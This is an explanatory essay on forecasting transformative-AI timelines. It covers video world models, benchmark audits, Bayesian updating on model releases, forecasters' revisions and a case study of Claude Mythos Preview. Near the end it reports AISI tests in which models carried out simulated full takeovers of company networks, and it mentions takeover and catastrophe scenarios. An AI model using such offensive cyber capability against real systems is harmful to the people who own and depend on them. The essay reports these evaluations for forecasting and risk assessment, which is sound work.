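Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second, according to The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). That leaves about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Each one becomes part of the input for later frames, so mistakes can build up.

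The action input lets researchers start from the same scene, try different actions and compare the results. Ordinary video generators are harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a clip because the model has captured the scene's physics, or only because the prompt said it would.

### From prediction to general intelligence

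The argument linking video to timelines has three steps. To predict well how a video continues, a model must have learned how things behave. General intelligence needs the same knowledge. Better video prediction therefore brings general intelligence closer.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for and against the first step. Supporters point to language models, which learned grammar and much else by predicting text. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that people learn about the world mainly through vision, which makes video a natural basis for a world model.

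One objection is that a network can produce realistic clips by reproducing common patterns from its training data. Another is that watching doesn't separate causes from correlations, whereas a child can tell them apart by interfering with things. Someone who had only watched barometers could predict a storm from a falling needle, but wouldn't know whether pushing the needle down would make it rain.

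The last step is also weak. Even if general intelligence requires physical knowledge, progress on that knowledge shortens a timeline only if the lack of it was holding AI back.

### Success inside the training range and failure outside it

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video generator learns a physical law or imitates examples. They trained networks from scratch on simulated clips of balls that followed exact laws of motion. Each network saw the first three frames of a clip and predicted the rest, and the researchers compared the balls' predicted velocities with the true ones.

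When the balls had sizes and speeds within the training range, the networks were nearly perfect. For a ball moving at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had a velocity error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when velocity was measured from a perfect video. For balls outside the training range, the same network's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range.

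More data didn't reliably help. On clips outside the training range, a medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips respectively. The networks seemed to copy the nearest example they had seen. For example, after training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network might make a slow ball reverse direction for no reason.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers used eight types of object, four to a scene, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. The share of physically implausible clips fell from 67% to 10% as the training data grew from 0.6 million clips of six combinations to 6 million clips of 60. The number of clips and their variety rose together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

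Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone isn't enough for a video generator to discover fundamental laws. They tested tiny networks on two-dimensional worlds, so this is far from proven for commercial models. A supporter of scaling could also reply that internet video covers nearly all everyday scenes. That would be enough for simulating an ordinary kitchen, but much less help with a new machine or an unusual experiment, where no similar video exists.

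### Realism and physical accuracy

For the Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three angles. A model receives the start of the video, or a single frame from it, and generates the next five seconds.

The benchmark then compares the generated video with the real one, partly by where movement happens:

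overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

If the real and generated movements each cover 100 squares of the picture and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. The full score also takes into account the timing and amount of movement, and how much the pictures differ. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real one as closely as two real recordings of the same experiment match each other.

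The best of the eight models scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated clip out of a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, hardly better than guessing, compared with 86.9% for the easiest model to spot. Realism and physical accuracy were not significantly correlated across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a correlation.

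Sora's score partly reflects its style. It often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the benchmark penalises this heavily. Checking for broken physical laws avoids that problem. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives clips a pass or fail on five laws, such as that solid objects can't pass through each other. But a clip in which nothing moves would break none of them, so these checks are useful only alongside a test of whether the right event happened.

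*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the benchmark and found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Better prompts, which also stopped much of the unwanted camera movement, doubled Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3 under the original scoring.

The date of the test mattered even more. In a single run in October 2025, with the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8, more than four times the first Sora's 10.0. By April 2026, most of that improvement had disappeared. Whatever caused the fall, a forecaster should record the date and prompts with any score for a model that runs on a company's servers.

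On the corrected benchmark, xAI's Grok Imagine Video led six models with 34.8 out of 100, and Sora 2 came fifth with 26.5. *World Models* (2026), a survey from the same month, concludes that current video generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether models can learn those laws from passive video alone. These results are for models from 2025 and early 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

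### Can video models reason?

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that video models could do for machine vision what large language models did for text, with one general model solving tasks it was never specifically trained for. Three of its researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ, so the optimistic and sceptical findings partly come from the same people.

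Wiedemer and colleagues prompted Google's Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2, and looked at the eight-second videos that came back. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes the results as early evidence that Veo 3 can solve simple tasks without special training. However, a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the two as one system and acknowledge that for some tasks the solution probably came from the language model. A forecaster can count those successes as evidence about what the product can do, but not about what a model learns from predicting video.

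Later studies graded the answers more strictly. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) found that Veo 3.1 ended with the right picture in 66% of cases and Sora 2 in 70%. When the whole video had to be right, both scored below 30%. For example, a marker can reach the exit of a maze by passing through a wall, and the last frame would still look like a solution.

*RISE-Video* (2026) tests whether models follow unstated rules. Veo 3.1 ranked second with 22.3% accuracy, and Sora 2 ranked third with 21.3%. In one task, a person drinks from a closed bottle. Only Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 2.3 showed the person unscrewing the cap first. On *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6, a model from 2024, scored 77% for visual quality but solved 1.6% of the tasks.

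Low scores today don't rule out high scores in 2030. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) likened the first Sora to GPT-1, which would have failed nearly all of today's language model tests. But forecasters of language models can use scaling laws and years of comparable scores, while *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* notes that video reasoning research has lacked the large training sets needed for reproducible scaling studies. The GPT-1 comparison therefore assumes that video models will improve as language models did, which is what a forecaster would want to measure.

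### Predicting abstract states instead of pixels

LeCun also wants AI to learn from video, but he thinks that generating pixels is the wrong way to do it. Consider a car driving past a tree. The car's position a second later is easy to predict, while the position of each leaf isn't. A model that has to produce the whole picture spends much of its capacity on leaves. *A Survey* (2025) describes LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, which predicts missing parts of a video as abstract representations:

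pixel error = |predicted frame − actual frame|²

abstract error = |predicted state − encoder(actual frame)|²

The encoder, a network that turns frames into states, can leave out unpredictable details. Sora compresses video too, but its decoder has to rebuild the picture, so the compressed version must keep details such as the leaves. With the abstract method, designers have to prevent training from settling on an encoder that gives every frame the same state, which would make the error zero and the model useless.

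One of Kang and colleagues' findings fits LeCun's complaint. Their networks prioritised colour, then size, velocity and shape, even though velocity is essential in mechanics and colour is irrelevant. For example, a network trained on red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball. Training on pictures may well put colour first because a wrong colour changes every pixel of an object, while a wrong shape changes only the pixels at its edges.

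Meta released a larger version, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. Its developers also trained a variant that takes a robot's actions as input, so that planning software can compare the predicted outcomes of several movements and choose the movement whose outcome is closest to a goal. Rädsch and colleagues cite research that combines the two approaches by using V-JEPA 2 to improve the physics of generated videos.

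An abstract model doesn't generate video, so its developers have to show its value by using it to control a robot or do some other task. This often provides better evidence, though it makes the launch duller. The fairest test of LeCun's argument would be to train an abstract model and a video generator on the same video with the same compute, then use each to control the same robot.

### How long a generated world lasts

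Interactive models have quickly become better at preserving the parts of their worlds that go out of view. Willison (2024) noticed that Oasis, a Minecraft imitation from late 2024, produced an entirely new landscape whenever the player looked up at the sky and back down. Genie 2, released soon afterwards, could reproduce some of what had gone out of view.

| Model | Announced | Reported duration |
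|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 10 to 20 seconds of interaction |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | "several minutes" at launch; one minute of consistency by later accounts |
| Genie 4 | 27 October 2026 | a few minutes of interaction; up to two minutes of consistency |

The two durations reported for Genie 3 are easy to misread. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Someone who compared this with the launch coverage of Genie 3 would think the new model was worse. Most likely, one Genie 3 figure is how long a session can run and the other is how long the scene reliably stays consistent. If the doubling is real, it took almost 15 months, and two data points are far too few to establish a trend.

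Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that details and objects still drift, especially in longer sessions, and that scenes with several independent agents remain difficult. It also says that Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and plan events as the world changes. A plausible chain of cause and effect in Genie 4 may therefore come from Gemini, which learned partly from text. This makes the clips poor evidence that video prediction alone leads to an understanding of causes.

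### Do agents trained inside do better outside?

For timelines, the most important potential use of these worlds is training other AI systems. Real robots are slow and break things, and programmers have to build ordinary simulators by hand. A model that could generate endless realistic practice worlds would remove much of that delay, damage and manual work.

The Tech Portal reports that DeepMind used Genie 3 to train SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, and that SIMA navigated to particular objects in generated warehouses. This shows that an agent can work inside Genie's worlds. There seems to be no published measure of how much the training improved SIMA anywhere else, and Google DeepMind still lists learning new skills in Genie 4 as a future application.

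Testing whether practice in generated worlds improves real-world performance requires two copies of an agent, one that gets this practice and one that uses the same compute for other training. Suppose practice raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 90% in generated warehouses, but only from 40% to 44% in a real one. A launch video could show the 50-point gain, but only 4 points, or 8% of it, carried over to the real warehouse. The rest might come from learning the simulator's mistakes, such as a gripper that never drops anything.

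A robotics experiment with Genie 4 has a related weakness. Gemini 4 Argon writes a step-by-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. If a caption says a robot picks up a glass, the simulation may show a successful grip because of the caption, even if a real robot would drop the glass. Simulating a plan this way could still catch some errors, but only trials with real robots can show how many.

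Commercial use is slightly better evidence than a demonstration. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, the driverless-car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. Waymo and DeepMind have the same parent company, so Waymo isn't an outside customer. A comparison of accident rates or test miles needed with and without the simulator would be much more informative.

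### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social video app on 30 September 2025. In March 2026 it announced it was closing the app, and the product ended on 26 April. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, also gives compute as the reason. Rahul M (2026), in *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?*, adds that the company wanted to focus on business customers and could move the chips to more profitable work such as coding. Disney's plan to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, agreed along with a licence for its characters, also fell through.

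The closure of Sora is good evidence about what video earned per chip in early 2026, but weak evidence about whether video leads to general intelligence. OpenAI may still have believed its 2024 argument when it closed the product, since it said that the Sora researchers would continue to work on world simulation for robotics. Making clips for the public uses a lot of chips and may do little to improve the underlying model, so a laboratory that still believed in world simulation could well have made the same decision. Later in the year, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI intended to bring Sora back.

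### Four ways a release could affect a timeline

| Route | What would shorten a timeline | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| General learning | Training on video improves abilities that have nothing to do with making video | Accuracy outside the training range; planning and reasoning scores with and without the video, at equal compute |
| Training environments | Agents learn skills in generated worlds and use them elsewhere | Success on real tasks or in hand-built simulators, with and without the practice |
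| Robotics | Robots learn new physical jobs with less real practice | Success with unfamiliar objects and buildings; hours of real robot data needed |
| Compute | A laboratory moves chips from video to research or language models | Video's share of the laboratory's compute before and after |

Moving compute from video to other work would help that work, but only slightly. If a laboratory spent 5% of its compute on video and moved all of it, its other work would have about 5% more. For a laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year, that is less than two weeks' growth. If the share were 20%, the gain would be about seven weeks' growth.

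How much the robotics route matters depends on what the forecaster thinks transformative AI requires. Someone who expects AI to transform society first through software and research could shift their robotics forecast by a decade without much change to their median date for transformative AI. For someone who thinks most of the economy will stay the same until machines can do physical work, robotics may be the main uncertainty.

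A striking demonstration deserves little weight on any of these routes, because companies can produce one whether or not the skills transfer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the claim that within five years companies will train useful robots mainly in generated worlds. If an impressive launch video is 95% likely when the claim is true and 80% likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and seeing the video raises the forecast from 20% to 23%. Suppose instead that outside researchers confirm that practice in generated worlds produces a large gain on real tasks. If that result is 40% likely when the claim is true and 4% likely when it is false, the ratio is 10, and the forecast rises from 20% to 71%.

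These probabilities are invented, and forecasters should substitute their own. With these numbers, about 13 independent demonstrations would provide as much evidence as one confirmed gain in transfer, and clips that one company chose for its own launches are not independent.

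## Decide how far one release should move the forecast

After checking the scores and allowing for what the laboratory withheld, a forecaster has to decide how much sooner or later to expect transformative AI. The calculation is short if there is already a prediction from each competing view.

Suppose a forecaster follows an index like the ECI and considers two views. "Steady" predicts that the next model will gain 5 points on the last one, and "fast" predicts 10. If releases come four months apart, those are rates of 15 and 30 points a year. Models scatter around either prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points. The forecaster starts with a 20% chance that "fast" is right, or odds of 1 to 4. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favour of "fast" is

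likelihood ratio = exp((gain − 7.5) × 5 / scatter²)

where 7.5 is the midpoint between the two predictions and 5 is the distance between them.

A gain of 8 gives a likelihood ratio of exp(0.5 × 5/9), or 1.3, and raises the probability of "fast" from 20% to 25%. The change is small because the gain, though 60% above the steady forecast, is below the fast one. A gain of 10 gives a ratio of 4 and raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

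If transformative AI requires a score 60 points above the previous model's, it arrives four years after that model under "steady" and two years after it under "fast". The average arrival date then depends only on the probability of each.

| Gain | Scatter | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "fast" | Average arrival after the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | | | 20% | 3.6 years |
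| 8 | 3 | 1.3 | 25% | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 3 | 4.0 | 50% | 3.0 years |
| 8 | 6 | 1.07 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 6 | 1.4 | 26% | 3.5 years |

With a scatter of 3, a gain of 8 brings the average forward by about a month, and a gain of 10 brings it forward by about seven months. Doubling the scatter to 6 divides the exponent by four, so even a gain of 10 brings the average forward by less than two months.

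But nobody knows that the target is 60 points away. If it is equally likely to be 30, 60 or 120 points away, the chance of arrival within three years is 40% before the release, 42% after a gain of 8 and 50% after a gain of 10. The gain of 10 raises the probability of "fast" by 30 percentage points but the forecast by only 10, because much of the uncertainty is about what score transformative AI would require.

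The formula also exaggerates the weight of extreme results. For a gain of 16, it gives a ratio of 112. But if there is a 5% chance that the score is meaningless, for example because the test was faulty, and a meaningless gain could be anything from 0 to 20, the ratio drops to about 7.

### When a result counts for less

A launch table may show large gains on many benchmarks that largely measure the same ability. If the results on n benchmarks depart from their predictions together, with correlation r, they are worth

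effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent results. Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Suppose each shows the equivalent of a 10-point gain. Someone who treats them as independent multiplies four ratios of 4 and gets 256, which raises "fast" from 20% to 98%. The correct ratio is about 5, which raises it to 56%.

Successive models from one laboratory also overlap, because they share data, methods and sometimes a base model. If one lands above the trend, the next probably will too. A forecaster should therefore raise expectations after the first model and compare the second with those. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both come in well above his expectations. He didn't consider this much of an update by itself, since some models will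 be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations even after those two. A repeated surprise like this is new evidence, and it is stronger because the models came from two companies.

The latest model also has an outsized effect on a fitted trend. If five models released four months apart lie exactly on a line rising 15 points a year, adding 5 points to the last model's score raises the fitted slope to 18 points a year. Adding them to the middle model's score instead wouldn't change the slope. With the higher last score, an analyst who suspected a recent acceleration and fitted only the last three models would get 22.5 points a year, which is 50% faster than the original trend.

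After Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon came out at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. He quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A trend based on few data points can still turn out to be right. METR had six data points when it first suggested that horizons were doubling every three to five months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, and later models supported the suggestion.

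An on-trend release should also change a forecast, usually by a little and in the opposite direction from an impressive one. In the example, a gain of exactly 5 lowers the probability of "fast" from 20% to 6%. Before the release, the forecaster should expect about a one-in-three chance of a gain above 7.5, which would raise the probability to 50% on average. A smaller gain would lower it to 6% on average. These outcomes average out to the original 20%, as they do with a laboratory's announcements and silences. A forecaster who expects the next release to shorten their timeline on average should therefore shorten it now.

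The spread of the forecast can still change. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty, one of its forecasters said that it should on average. But the forecaster added that uncertainty might grow if timelines seemed to be getting longer, because the probability would then spread over more years.

### When a result counts for more

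A gain matters more if it comes from a method that can still be scaled up, as reinforcement learning could be at first. Five extra points are a one-time gain equal to about four months of steady progress, but if they come from such a method, they are also evidence about the next several models.

Greenblatt thinks he had overlooked something like this in programming. When a task takes little effort to check, developers can easily train models on it, and the model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes for as long as someone pays for the compute. On two large software projects, his setup completed what looked to him like three to twelve months of useful human work, though the code quality was low. He now estimates that time horizons on such tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected about four times, so he had nearly ruled this result out.

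The probability a forecaster gave to a result beforehand also limits how much it can change their mind. Bayes' rule can be written as

new probability / old probability = P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result overall)

The probability of a result under a hypothesis can't exceed 1, so a result that seemed 50% likely can at most double the probability of any hypothesis, while one that seemed 4% likely can multiply it by up to 25. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given about 4% to the sort of acceleration seen in 2026. Seeing it could therefore justify a very large update, but only towards hypotheses that had predicted it.

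The cause of a gain can matter more than its size. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the old pace, and a laboratory is now moving twice as fast. If hiring caused the speed-up and the pace stays where it is, the milestone is three years away. If the laboratory's own AI caused it and the pace keeps doubling every year, the milestone is about 19 months away. Today's benchmark scores could be the same in both cases. METR studied Anthropic and attributed about 80% of the company's current speed-up to AI. That finding therefore had more bearing on timelines than a launch with equally good scores would have.

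### Greenblatt and GPT-5

Before GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt had given reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily checked programming tasks. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

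These changes imply likelihood ratios of about 1.9 and 1.2 against arrival by those dates. He took ten points away from the years before 2029 and moved half of them to the next four years. A forecaster can therefore remove much of the probability of early arrival without becoming much more sceptical about the following decade.

GPT-5 was roughly on trend. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, also judged the model's time horizon and FrontierMath score to be in line with past progress. Greenblatt still moved his forecast because he had given substantial probability to much faster progress, and an on-trend result counts against that, just as a gain of 5 counts against "fast" in the example.

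He expected horizons to double about every 170 days. Reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would take doublings every 96 days, and he gave that milestone about a 25% chance. Even if it were reached, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research longer still. He also thought a year of on-trend progress made an early plateau less likely, which could have raised his figure for 2033, but he didn't think this outweighed the absence of unusually fast progress.

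A reader objected that he was over-updating on a single model. OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model to match its competitors and put pressure on their prices, or might not have wanted to alarm the public. There was some evidence that GPT-5 wasn't OpenAI's best model. A commenter on an earlier Redwood Research post had quoted the company's statement that it would be many months before it released a model capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

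Greenblatt replied on the Redwood Research page that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He said the launch had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year, and conceded that a different title might have been more accurate. His post supports this, because its argument relies on a doubling time of about 135 days across the models of 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, and on the absence of a very large jump even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning. The reader's other complaint, that METR's tasks and SWE-bench cover only a narrow part of software work, was stronger. Greenblatt himself later estimated a 20-fold difference between kinds of programming task, so the choice of tasks can matter a great deal.

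By spring 2026 he had reversed the update, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. Besides the run of strong models and the software projects, he cited a large expected increase in training compute and signs that better harnesses would make existing models more useful. He still saw models' poor judgement as a serious limitation, and thought their judgement was improving more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

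### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The largest change to its forecast before November 2026 had little to do with any release. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

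The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half, based on METR's revised tasks, three new models and a reexamination of the older data.

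Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his median. Opus 4.6 was also one of the three new models behind the faster doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice. Lifland's median moved about as far, though the group's list of reasons doesn't include him lowering the requirement.

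Personal estimates are noisy even without new evidence. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then withdrew this after looking more closely at his numbers and moved towards slightly longer timelines. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If a forecaster's answer can change that much on a second look, a shift from 20% to 22% after a launch may just be noise. Calculating the likelihood ratio and applying it to the last recorded forecast is safer than making a new forecast from scratch.

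In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines, even though several major models had come out since April. They had added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. If the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially, then

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

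Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift needed at 20, which leaves 4.25 doublings of the amount above 1. The doubling time was harder to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the later figure came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Allowing for this gave about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the pace was slower.

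| Doubling time | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Surveys, taken at face value | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Surveys, with Mythos Preview placed on the trend | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |

Treating one above-trend model as the new normal would have brought the date forward by more than six months.

Kokotajlo was also struck that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave him about the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached it, because he chose the parameters for all three methods himself. The group also acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

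### Updates after METR's November report

The group changed its forecasts much more after METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that could take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters came to expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest single source of the change. It gave direct evidence about the assumption that had lengthened their forecast the previous December, which was that AI would speed up research only a little before it could automate coding.

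Moving the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Whether METR's report justifies that large an update depends on what the forecaster already believed. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The low end of METR's interval for the acceleration in Anthropic's scores was 1.5, so anyone who shared Greenblatt's expectation had good reason to update a lot. Zvi made only minor changes because he had already believed what the laboratories said about their own progress. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

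Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sounded more alarmed. He saw "a reasonable chance" that AI would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prospect of a government falling that soon an outlier, and reports that even most people in this community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. It also quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called for far more concrete evidence. Naam argues that forecasters should instead update on OpenAI's and Google's records of real work, which show slower progress.

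| Revision | Change | Main reason given | Weight on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, after GPT-5 | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029: 25% to 15% | 2025 was slower than the fast scenario | Minor, by his account |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | The same by the end of 2028: about 15% to just under 30% | Several strong models and very large software tasks | Little for any one model |
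| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster doubling of time horizons | Perhaps a third or more, for Opus 4.6 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Slightly shorter | New methods gave similar dates | Little; adjusted for Mythos Preview being above trend |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2030 to 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic | None identified |

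Kokotajlo's April revision is the only one in which a single model clearly accounted for much of the change. That part of the change depended on his impression of what Opus 4.6 could do, which another forecaster can't easily check. Lifland's November revision was about twice as large, but it relied on data from one company, Anthropic, and much of that data was redacted. The data covered many models, but that won't help if Anthropic's speed-up is peculiar to Anthropic.

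## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, which would use it to secure their own programs under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

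Nearly everyone else had to judge the model from Anthropic's own figures. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) compared Mythos with the best competitor Anthropic had listed in each row of results. Mythos's median lead in the 17 rows it won was 13.1 points, but nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

The most important evidence about timelines was a chart of AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's models had followed a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above it. In the system card, Anthropic tried placing the break in the trend at each of the three preceding models, and found that the slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The highest ratio comes from putting the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves only one new model to determine the second slope. That model's error bars were wide because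 few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. Anthropic considered its choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, and wrote that it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

### What the trend predicted

GPT-5.2 Pro had set the ECI record in December 2025 with about 155. At 15 points a year, the record should have reached about 160 by 7 April. Epoch AI hadn't published a score for Mythos Preview, but outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. So the model was about on the industry-wide trend.

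Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's own earlier models. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's chart and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of eight points in 61 days, when the old trend line predicted fewer than three. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, multiplies those two months by the 4.3 ratio to get its headline figure. At the old rate, the eight-point gain would have taken only about six months.

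The chart also used a general release date for Opus 4.6, in February, but a restricted preview date for Mythos Preview, in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A gain of eight points over the 61 days to the preview is 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. Over the four months to general release, the same gain is about 24 points a year, or one and a half times the old rate.

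Some first-day estimates were worse. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a commenter considered converting the model's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified into a time horizon 5.7 times as long as Opus 4.6's, which would mean a doubling every 24 days. But OpenAI's audit had already found faulty tests in at least 16% of that benchmark's problems. Such a high score probably means the model had memorized some of the expected solutions or happened to match them, so it is a poor basis for estimating a time horizon.

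A more ordinary forecast for the time horizon starts from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model released two months later should reach about 17 hours.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model later in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

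The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

METR added the model to its chart on 8 May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace, and contains the forecast of 17 hours. METR's tasks were too short to show how far above the forecast the model might be.

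Days later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's original result. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models substantially exceeded that trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

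Differences between versions caused a lot of confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) explains that some evaluators had tested an early version about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. METR's horizon estimate was also for an early version. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found that the version Anthropic distributed was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13), while GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5).

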